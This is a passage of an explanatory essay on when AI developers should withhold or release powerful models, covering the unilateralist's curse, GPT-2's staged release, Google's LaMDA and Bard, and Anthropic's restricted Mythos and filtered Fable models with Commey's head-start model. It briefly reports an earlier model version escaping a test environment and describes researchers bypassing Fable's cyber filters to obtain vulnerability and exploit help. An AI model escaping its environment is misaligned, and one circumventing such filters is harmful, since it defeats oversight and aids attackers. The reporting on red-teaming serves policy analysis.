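Honest mistakes also raise *r*, the chance that someone else releases, but by themselves they seldom justify releasing. If each rival had a 5% chance of error, a gatekeeper would need 44 rivals before *r* passed 89.5%, the level at which the earlier calculation favoured release. If each rival erred one time in five, eleven would be enough. The main danger is that a few developers misjudge the risk and the rest, expecting such a mistake, release first.

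Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Gatekeepers can share their evidence, although sometimes the evidence is dangerous to share and sometimes people still disagree after seeing it. Each can also ask what the system is probably worth if all the others have judged it too dangerous, because that is when a lone decision to release would matter. Suppose the true value of an initiative and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should go ahead only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only when it is above 1.

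Gatekeepers can also leave the decision to the group, through existing law or a vote, even if they still disagree. If five gatekeepers each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of a wrongful release is 22.6% when any one of them can release the AI alone, but about 0.1% when they follow the majority. If they cannot communicate, each can estimate how the group would vote and act on that. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the following year agreed on safety guidelines.

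The vote lowers the risk so much in this calculation because the gatekeepers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will be wrong together, and a majority vote leaves the risk at 5%. A vote also fails if one participant intends to release regardless of the outcome. Limiting the vote to those able to release favours enthusiasts, since people who thought the technology too dangerous may never have built it.

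*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse is not a general flaw of collective action, because agents who know about it can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, and they proposed the higher bars for acting themselves. But to allow for the curse, a developer has to know how many others could release and accept that its own confidence may be why it alone favors release.

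*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse is bad, citing the many mavericks in history whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against him. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that a bias towards acting alone may have done them good. The historical argument is also harder to apply to a release that could end civilisation, because nobody could look back on a history in which such a gamble had failed, so the absence of failures is weak evidence that the gambles were wise.

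## GPT-2 and LaMDA: two early models that were held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it. OpenAI controlled access to the model but knew from the start that other researchers could build something similar. In this case, release meant letting more people use the model by downloading its weights, which OpenAI could not take back.

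OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue coherently for a page, although OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and some samples contained errors such as fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abusive posts and spam. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to Mint (2026).

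OpenAI lost little by holding back the full model, since it had no product built on GPT-2. Most of the loss fell on outside researchers and developers who wanted it for writing tools, translation or chatbots. They soon used the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry, so they missed only what the full model would have added.

OpenAI hoped only that holding back GPT-2 would limit how many groups reproduced it at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

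### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI settled on what it called staged release, publishing larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time so it could study the effects of each before releasing the next.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the largest published version | What other developers could do or had done |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some could reproduce the full model, in OpenAI's view |
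| May | 355 million | Many could train a model as capable as this version, in OpenAI's view |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | Two students had published a full-size replica, and others had released larger models |

OpenAI's reasons for its release decisions changed during 2019. In February it stressed misuse, but by May it was also citing others' ability to build similar models. In November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and motivated people could reproduce it.

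The research done during the delay was not very reassuring. The Middlebury Institute's terrorism researchers adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, none of whom had working code. Most of them lacked the skills, and interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would have been much harder to observe.

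OpenAI also had a narrower reason for publishing the last version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported in November that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little danger. By the same measure it may have added little benefit, although credibility to readers doesn't measure how well a model completes code.

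### Undoing the hold for $50,000

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who published the replica, were master's students at Brown University and had never worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe adapting the code of GROVER, a similar model, and collecting web pages through links on Reddit, as OpenAI had. They estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. On most standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. They argued that publishing it was reasonable because so many other people could replicate GPT-2 and because large models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

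Reproducing GPT-2 was somewhat harder than this suggests. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size for about a week on hardware more powerful than OpenAI's. In *Addendum* he reports that it turned out much worse, scoring 43.8 against GPT-2's 18.7 on one test of prediction error, where lower is better. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest published version of GPT-2. He had intended to release it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

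Others besides Leahy held back. The company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and GROVER's developers at first withheld their larger versions. But it took only one group to publish a full-size replica, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. OpenAI and the students also gave each other reasons to release, since OpenAI cited what others could build and the students cited how many people could copy OpenAI's work.

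In 2024, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it withheld GPT-2, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that he suspected fewer people would have replicated the model if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. If he is right, a gatekeeper can raise *r*, the chance that somebody else releases a comparable system, by refusing to release its own as well as by releasing it. This is one participant's suspicion, but it fits well with the subtitle of the students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

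A longer delay would have become steadily harder to maintain. Clark estimated that by 2024 training GPT-2 cost about $250. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of matching it at about $73, roughly 600 times less than in 2019 (quoted in Willison 2026). By the autumn of 2019 OpenAI no longer expected the delay to keep such models out of circulation. Even after others had released larger models, it kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought this precedent might be useful but that the staged release itself was not, because the work was so easy to replicate.

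### Was it publicity?

Many researchers thought OpenAI held back GPT-2 for publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists before the announcement, and quoted a researcher who complained that reporters had seen results from the large model but no researcher he knew had. IEEE Spectrum quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, who found the technology itself unremarkable.

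OpenAI benefited from the attention it received for withholding GPT-2. A developer that calls its model too dangerous to publish also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful, so withholding it is not necessarily a loss. This does not prove that OpenAI acted for publicity. Its representatives said they had never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous, only that they were not sure it was safe.

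The complaint that OpenAI offered too little evidence is stronger. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, and Clark later agreed in part. OpenAI had compared synthetic news with real articles, but had run no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. By contrast, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in 2026, it could point to thousands of software vulnerabilities the model had found.

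Clark says that every harm on OpenAI's list eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. In his view, the most disruptive use so far was generating low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. He also thinks that abuse became common only once the technology was very easy to use, whereas in 2019 a spammer would have had to write software around GPT-2 and discard much of its output.

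Little harm followed each release of GPT-2, which shows that the model was too weak and awkward to do much damage, and that OpenAI could probably have published it in February without serious harm. This is poor evidence about stronger models. A gatekeeper who took it as proof that such warnings are always exaggerated would be generalising from a case in which *p*, the chance of disaster, was very low.

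### Google keeps its chatbot inside

Google had more to lose than OpenAI, both by releasing its model and by waiting. In 2021 it announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) and warned that people might misuse it and that it could amplify biased, hateful or misleading material, according to MarketBeat (2023). Releasing LaMDA would have meant letting the public talk to a chatbot that ran on Google's computers and that Google could withdraw at any time.

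By early 2021, Google researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer were pressing the company to release a chatbot they had built, which was more powerful than anything else then available. Managers stalled and the two men left, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fox Business republished.

Google had commercial as well as safety reasons for caution. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on advertisements. Grant and Metz, reporting for the *New York Times* in December 2022, also described a fear that false or offensive answers would damage a brand Google had spent decades building. In the earlier inequality, *V*, the marginal value of release, may have been negative for Google even if the public would have benefited. As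 long as no rival had a popular chatbot, keeping LaMDA internal was both the cautious choice and the profitable one.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly became a sensation. At a staff meeting in December, a Google employee asked whether the company, which had had LaMDA for a while, had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported.

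Google was already moving faster. Managers declared a "code red", and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected the work of numerous groups. According to Grant and Metz, the staff reassigned to help develop and release AI products included people from Trust and Safety, a department that would ordinarily urge caution. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) quotes an internal memo with instructions for the LaMDA team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects. Employees were soon testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard.

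Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Two days later its parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value as its shares fell by as much as 9%. In *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger attribute the fall to a factual error by Bard in a promotional video and to a disappointing company event, which fed fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Investors were reacting both to an unreliable product and to signs that Google was behind, so the fall does not show whether Google should have waited longer or started sooner.

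Dean had been right about the reputational risk, and Google had not fixed its cause, the model's invented answers. In April, after Google had opened Bard to the public, Pichai said in a television interview that such answers were to be expected and that nobody in the field had solved the problem, as Murray (2023) reported in *Fortune*. Google's early remedy was a button for checking Bard's answers with an ordinary search. Google had lowered its standard for release, and the main change since the autumn was a competitor's success.

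### Cheap copies and a visible prize

Google and OpenAI faced different kinds of pressure. Once there were copies of GPT-2, OpenAI could prevent less by withholding the model, but the copies didn't make it more valuable. Google saw from ChatGPT how many people wanted a chatbot, and so believed it was losing more by withholding LaMDA, without anyone having to deceive its managers or argue with them about safety.

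ChatGPT was also a substitute for LaMDA, but that gave Google only a partial reason to release LaMDA. The public would now get false answers from a chatbot whether or not Google released one. Google's reputation, though, was at risk only from its own chatbot. OpenAI's release did little to reduce that risk, although it may have helped slightly by getting people used to chatbots that make mistakes.

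A rival's success can also mislead a gatekeeper about what it gave up by holding a model back. Mustafa Suleyman, who had worked at Google and later ran Microsoft's AI division, said that LaMDA was ["ChatGPT before ChatGPT"], as reported in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. In one internal comparison, LaMDA solved a riddle that ChatGPT got wrong. But professional writers who tried LaMDA found its prose dull and full of clichés, and an earlier launch might have attracted more complaints than users. ChatGPT's popularity only suggests what LaMDA would have been worth a year or two earlier.

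Bard's release led to the false answers and embarrassment that Google had feared. A company can survive that kind of harm, and users can often correct it. The release is therefore weak evidence for releasing a model whose misuse would be irreversible, and Bard's bad start does little to justify having held it back.

### The first Claude

Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, faced a similar choice before ChatGPT existed. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of offering it to the public, and had begun to offer it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

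Amodei has since said that he worried about setting off a race, and that the decision was commercially very expensive and probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Anthropic, as the gatekeeper, bore much of the loss itself, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, and it learned the size of that loss from a competitor, as Google did.

Anthropic held back the first Claude, but the race began anyway. One popular chatbot, ChatGPT, was enough to make the much larger Google hurry, which suggests that Amodei's worry was reasonable. Anthropic's restraint could have delayed the race by a few months at most, and nobody has shown what those months achieved for safety. The argument hardly depends on whether the first Claude was too weak to be dangerous, because Anthropic feared how competitors would respond to it, and they could respond to a harmless product as readily as to a dangerous one.

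Anthropic waited until the gap had narrowed, which limited how much Claude's launch could add to the race but let a competitor go first. The loss did not ruin the company, whose annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April 2026, according to Mint.

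## Claude Mythos: nine weeks from restricted access to a public version

On 7 April 2026, four years after holding back the first Claude, Anthropic announced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. The general-purpose model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Release here means giving more people access. Anthropic did not publish the weights, so it could still withdraw the model, and it briefly did so in June.

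The model's skill at attack worried Anthropic most. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits (working methods of attack). Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview overnight for a way to run their own code on another machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists skill at exploit development as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

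*Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan to let defenders use the model first. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It set no end date for this head start and said wider release would depend on new safeguards. Theorists have tried to calculate how long such a head start should last.

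According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic was therefore free to decide which safeguards would be good enough.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Anthropic's position on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff | Internal use only |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | It would try new safeguards on a weaker model first |
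| 22 May | The same organisations | No company had strong enough safeguards |
| 2 June | About 150 more, once they met security requirements | It had yet to develop them |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | They were robust enough for general release |
| 12 June | Nobody, for either new model | The US government had intervened |
| 1 July | The public again, and some US organisations for Mythos 5 | It had added a stricter cyber filter |

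### Who paid for the delay

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales and did not estimate the loss in its announcements. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which together are small compared with its annual revenue. The lost sales were probably smaller than nine weeks without a general release would suggest, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity. It planned to include the public version in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had more capacity. Selling Mythos in April might have left less computing power for customers already paying for other models.

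Customers lost whatever Mythos could do beyond the models they could already buy. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in a survey that it made them about four times as productive, but they were comparing it with having no AI. The payments company Stripe reported that the public version changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. Both figures are closer to the total value in the earlier example (60) than to the marginal value (10), because neither measures the advantage over Opus.

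Software makers outside the programme lacked the best available help in finding flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 had been admitted or invited by then. The others had weaker tools, which were still useful. Business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But the June release did little for these defenders, because the public version routes most security work to an older model.

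### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5, the public version, and Claude Mythos 5, the restricted one, have the same weights. When someone sends Fable a request about hacking, a detector reads the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. If the request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable receive a refusal unless they have set up the same handover.

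The filters cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers, and some work on building other frontier models. According to Anthropic, they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, Fable performs virtually as well as Mythos.

The lone gatekeeper's inequality shows why a developer might accept filters that block too much. The earlier illustrative figures were a marginal value of 10, a loss of 1,000 and a 5% chance of disaster. If filters reduce the value by a twentieth, to 9.5, release is worthwhile once the chance of disaster falls below about 0.94%, compared with about 0.99% at the full value. Losing some harmless uses therefore makes little difference if the filters cut the chance of disaster more than fivefold.

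That calculation averages over everyone. A programmer may rarely notice the filters, while a security researcher may find that they block the whole job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concludes that Fable gives no more help than Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Biologists lost a great deal too. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, but Fable sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. In the thought experiments, a cure is the classic reason to release a contained AI, but here much of the model's value for finding cures remained restricted.

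Safety then depends on whether the filters can block misuse. An automated attacker that could retry and rewind its conversations completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.8, but 5% with Fable. In a public contest against very similar filters on Opus 4.8, people made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden tasks. Unlike real attackers, however, the contestants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's developer interface.

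The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable to answer individual questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes take it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic launched the model.

Filtering requests does not remove other dangers. Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Keeping the model restricted would not have removed that danger. The model might also do harm that no user asked for. *Overview*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, says earlier versions of that model had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic judged the risk from the model's own misbehaviour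 very low, but acknowledged that public access created new routes to harm, including through governments and other AI developers that use it.

### What the nine weeks bought

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the first progress update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla's trial of the model led it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is the clearest benefit of the head start, because Mozilla fixed the flaws as well as finding them.

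Open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, was a harder case. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that severe. Anthropic had told maintainers about roughly 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had patched 75. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 confirmed patches out of 1,596 reports, or about 6%.

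Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A severe flaw took two weeks on average to fix. By convention, developers get 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, so a developer who received a report on 7 April still had almost four weeks left when Fable came out. More patches were probably available by then, but an unfiltered release in June would very likely have given attackers the model while many of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

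The model had not become less dangerous either. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that in UK AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models but could not reliably attack well-defended networks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that in May a newer version completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and one on an industrial control system in three of ten. Mythos 5 matched the result on the company network but failed to complete the industrial attack. UK AISI judged it capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once it was inside them.

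The case for releasing Fable therefore rests mainly on the filters, and the nine weeks gave Anthropic time to build them. It first tried new cyber restrictions on Opus 4.7, as ITPro reported. In the month before Fable's launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem.

### The rivals Anthropic expected

In April, Anthropic wrote that abilities similar to Mythos's would soon spread, perhaps to less careful developers. On 2 June, it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

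UK AISI had found no public equivalent to Mythos Preview by the time Fable came out. The strongest fully public model it had tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse than Mythos Preview on expert-level cyber tasks. The gap was wider in Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, a test that divides building an exploit into 16 measurable achievements. GPT-5.5 averaged 4.4, Opus 4.8 averaged 5.6 and Mythos Preview averaged 9.9. OpenAI had also restricted its most capable cyber tools to vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

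The June announcement compares Fable's scores with those of competing models, but it does not give a competitor's release as a reason for launching. It says the safeguards were ready. The forecast of 6 to 12 months would have been a weak reason to release in June rather than, say, August, but it was a much better reason to hurry with the patches, because an attacker using another developer's model can't exploit a flaw that a maintainer has already repaired.

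### Three days in public

On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government could now overrule Anthropic's decision to release them.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's filters. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when tested on the same material, and that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested could write the exploit code.

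If those tests are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had not cited comparable systems to justify the launch, but it now cited them to argue that this failure was minor. It still trained another filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

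The government's intervention shows that pressure can also work against release. Officials would have shared the blame if someone had used Fable in a serious attack, but programmers had to deal with the extra false alarms. The stricter filter may have been sensible, but little in Anthropic's account suggests the original bypass was dangerous enough to require a complete shutdown.

### Caution, commerce or publicity

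The speed of Anthropic's change of position is the hardest fact to reconcile with its account. On 2 June it still described the necessary safeguards as undeveloped, and a week later it released the model with safeguards it called robust enough. The filters may have existed by 2 June, but Anthropic had not finished testing them. The contest results in the system card, for example, run up to 5 June.

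Anthropic had also relaxed one of its requirements. On 2 June it wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in the way of legitimate work. The filters it launched were strong but imprecise, and it openly said that it had put broad coverage first so that it could release Fable sooner. That choice mostly inconvenienced people with harmless requests. Launching before UK AISI had finished was more worrying, because other people would suffer if the filters failed.

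Commercial pressure could explain the hurry. Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and the company expected very high demand. Fable's filters against copying the model and building competing ones may also protect Anthropic's business, although the company gives safety reasons for both. But a company that wanted to speed up medicine and software engineering would have hurried as well. Anthropic's documents are not enough to tell these motives apart, and both are reasons to release the model. If Anthropic had cared only about revenue, it would have had little reason to wait until June or to annoy paying customers with such broad filters.

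Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* calls the programme "a fantastic PR move". It says Mythos is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details needed to check its claims. Withholding the model did bring publicity, as it had with GPT-2. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described the newly launched model as one once deemed too dangerous to release, which is good advertising for an expensive product.

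The complaint about missing details is fair, though publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues partly addressed it by publishing cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that will let outsiders later confirm which findings Anthropic already had in April. The dispute over finding vulnerabilities matters less than it seems, because Anthropic agrees that public models can find many of them and restricted Mythos largely because of its skill at exploiting them. UK AISI's independent tests support that concern, and Mozilla's repairs show that the model was useful.

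The evidence fits the view that Anthropic had a genuine safety concern, then launched in a hurry with safeguards that were probably adequate. Publicity may have reduced what Anthropic lost by restricting access, but it does not explain why the company kept the cyber and biology abilities restricted after Fable went on sale.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the split in later versions. It described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model it had released, and said that incidents during cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. In October it expanded its verification programme for security professionals into three levels of access and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. Security teams could then apply for access to restricted abilities without waiting for an invitation to Glasswing.

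By November the restrictions and the verification programme also covered Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, as ordinary models had acquired the abilities that had made Mythos exceptional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommended for everyday work, scored 81.3% without safeguards on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

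Fable 5.2 sent most flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, the same model as in June, while vetted users could apply for Mythos 5.2. Flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said it had substantially reduced false alarms in biology. Fable's price had fallen from $10 to $8 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes.

Anthropic also made an exception to one of its monitoring rules. In June it had required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This was still the default in November, but eligible customers could use Fable 5.2 without any storage until a new monitoring system was ready. Anthropic accepted weaker misuse detection for those customers so they could keep using the model.

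## What delay buys when others can obtain an equivalent

Anthropic gave selected defenders nine weeks with Claude Mythos before a public version went on sale. Two papers from July 2026 address how long such a head start should last. Both concern AI models that help attackers as well as defenders, and in both, release means giving more people access. In Bostrom's models, waiting helps because safety work makes the system less dangerous. In the two papers, the AI remains as dangerous as before, and a delay helps only if defenders protect themselves before attackers get the same abilities elsewhere.

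### Who is kept waiting

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey starts with a laboratory that has built a model and must decide whether to publish its weights. If it restricts access, everyone else who wants the model's abilities has to get them another way. They might steal the weights, train another model on the original's answers, pay a middleman for access, build their own model, or wait for a foreign company to publish something similar.

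Commey combines all these routes into a substitution rate, λ, the yearly rate at which a group obtains a substitute good enough for the task. He assumes the rate is constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years. For sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, he sets λ at 0.95, an average wait of about 1.05 years. For defenders he sets it at 0.70, an average wait of about 1.43 years. A small utility company or a volunteer who maintains open-source software can't steal weights and may have no other way to get a substitute. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

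At these rates, the adversaries find a substitute first about 58% of the time (0.95/1.65). Commey proves more generally that whenever adversaries have the higher substitution rate, withholding gives them more time with the capability than it gives defenders. If defenders have the higher rate, withholding delays adversaries more, as its supporters intend.

Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. What it adds for a group is therefore the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute, which after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). This is the marginal value of release, worked out for each group separately:

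| Group | Substitution rate | Added by release, after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

The table assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone. Over one year, a model 28% more useful for attack than for defence would add as much for sophisticated adversaries as for defenders. Which group gains more also depends on the rates. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and release adds 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

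### Why holding back can still be right

Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model that was free and easy to get, but would not go to much trouble to find one, so nearly everything they can do with it depends on the release. Publication is also irreversible, because developers cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

Suppose that, over one year, full access is worth 10 units to defenders and lets sophisticated adversaries do 10 units of harm and opportunists 2. Release then gives defenders 10 × 0.50 = 5.0 units of benefit but adds 3.9 units of harm by sophisticated adversaries and 2 by opportunists, for a net loss of 0.9. If opportunists could do only 0.5 units of harm, release would bring a net gain of 0.6, but an expected irreversible loss of more than 0.6 would make it a net loss again.

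In a simplified version of the model, Commey proves that the case for publishing gets stronger as adversaries find substitutes faster, since withholding then prevents less. There may be a rate above which publishing is the better choice, but there may be no such rate if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough.

Over a long horizon, the delay prevents little of the harm from sophisticated adversaries. If future harm is discounted at 5% a year, adversaries who obtain an equivalent at a rate of 0.95 a year do 95% as much harm under restriction as they would if the laboratory published the weights today. But this calculation assumes the model stays equally dangerous forever. Much of the danger probably comes early, before defenders have repaired the flaws the model can find, so a delay at that stage prevents more harm than the 5% reduction suggests.

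Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with very few safeguards. He tests them on three sets of 2,048 combinations of assumptions, each set covering wider ranges than the last. Each policy is best under some assumptions. When opportunistic misuse is low, the best head start for defenders is usually zero, which amounts to publishing immediately with safeguards. When it is high, the best head start is two years, the longest he allows, however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

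Safeguards in published weights can be worth having even though skilled users can remove them, because many opportunists won't. They do harm if they hinder defenders more than they deter misuse. Commey concludes that the ranking of policies depends as much on their other benefits and on worst-case losses as on substitution speed. He kept the order of those benefits fixed in every test, and calls this his most consequential assumption.

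### How likely nine weeks is to be enough

Defenders gain nothing from early access until they turn it into protection, by finding flaws, writing patches and getting people to install them. Commey counts a head start as successful only if they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* a year and the head start lasts *τ* years, his Proposition 5 gives the chance of success as

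*μ*/(*μ* + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*))

where λ is the adversaries' substitution rate. The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if there is no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the public release.

Suppose defenders deploy at a rate of 2 a year, or after six months on average, the adversaries' rate is 0.95 a year, and the head start lasts nine weeks, or 0.173 years. The chance of success is then 2/2.95 × (1 − *e*^(−0.51)), or 0.678 × 0.400, which is about 27%. The nine weeks come from Mythos, but the rates are assumptions, so this is not an estimate of how well Project Glasswing worked. The table varies the deployment rate and the length of the head start, with the adversaries' rate kept at 0.95.

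| Deployment rate per year | Nine weeks | 24 weeks | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 35% | 56% |
| 2 | 27% | 50% | 68% |
| 2.5 (Commey's baseline) | 33% | 58% | 72% |

The 27% would rise only to 29% if adversaries could never find a substitute. Adversaries hardly matter over so short a period, and the main obstacle is how slowly defenders deploy. Adversaries matter much more over longer periods. In another of Commey's examples, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and so does an unlimited one.

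The lowest rate in the table comes from a rough check against Anthropic's figures for open-source software. Maintainers had patched 75 of about 530 serious flaws by 22 May, which would imply a rate of about 1.2 a year if they had received every report on 7 April. Many reports went out later, so maintainers were probably faster than that. But a patch protects nobody until users install it. The formula also leaves out defenders who never got access and patches that don't work.

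### A race between patch and exploit

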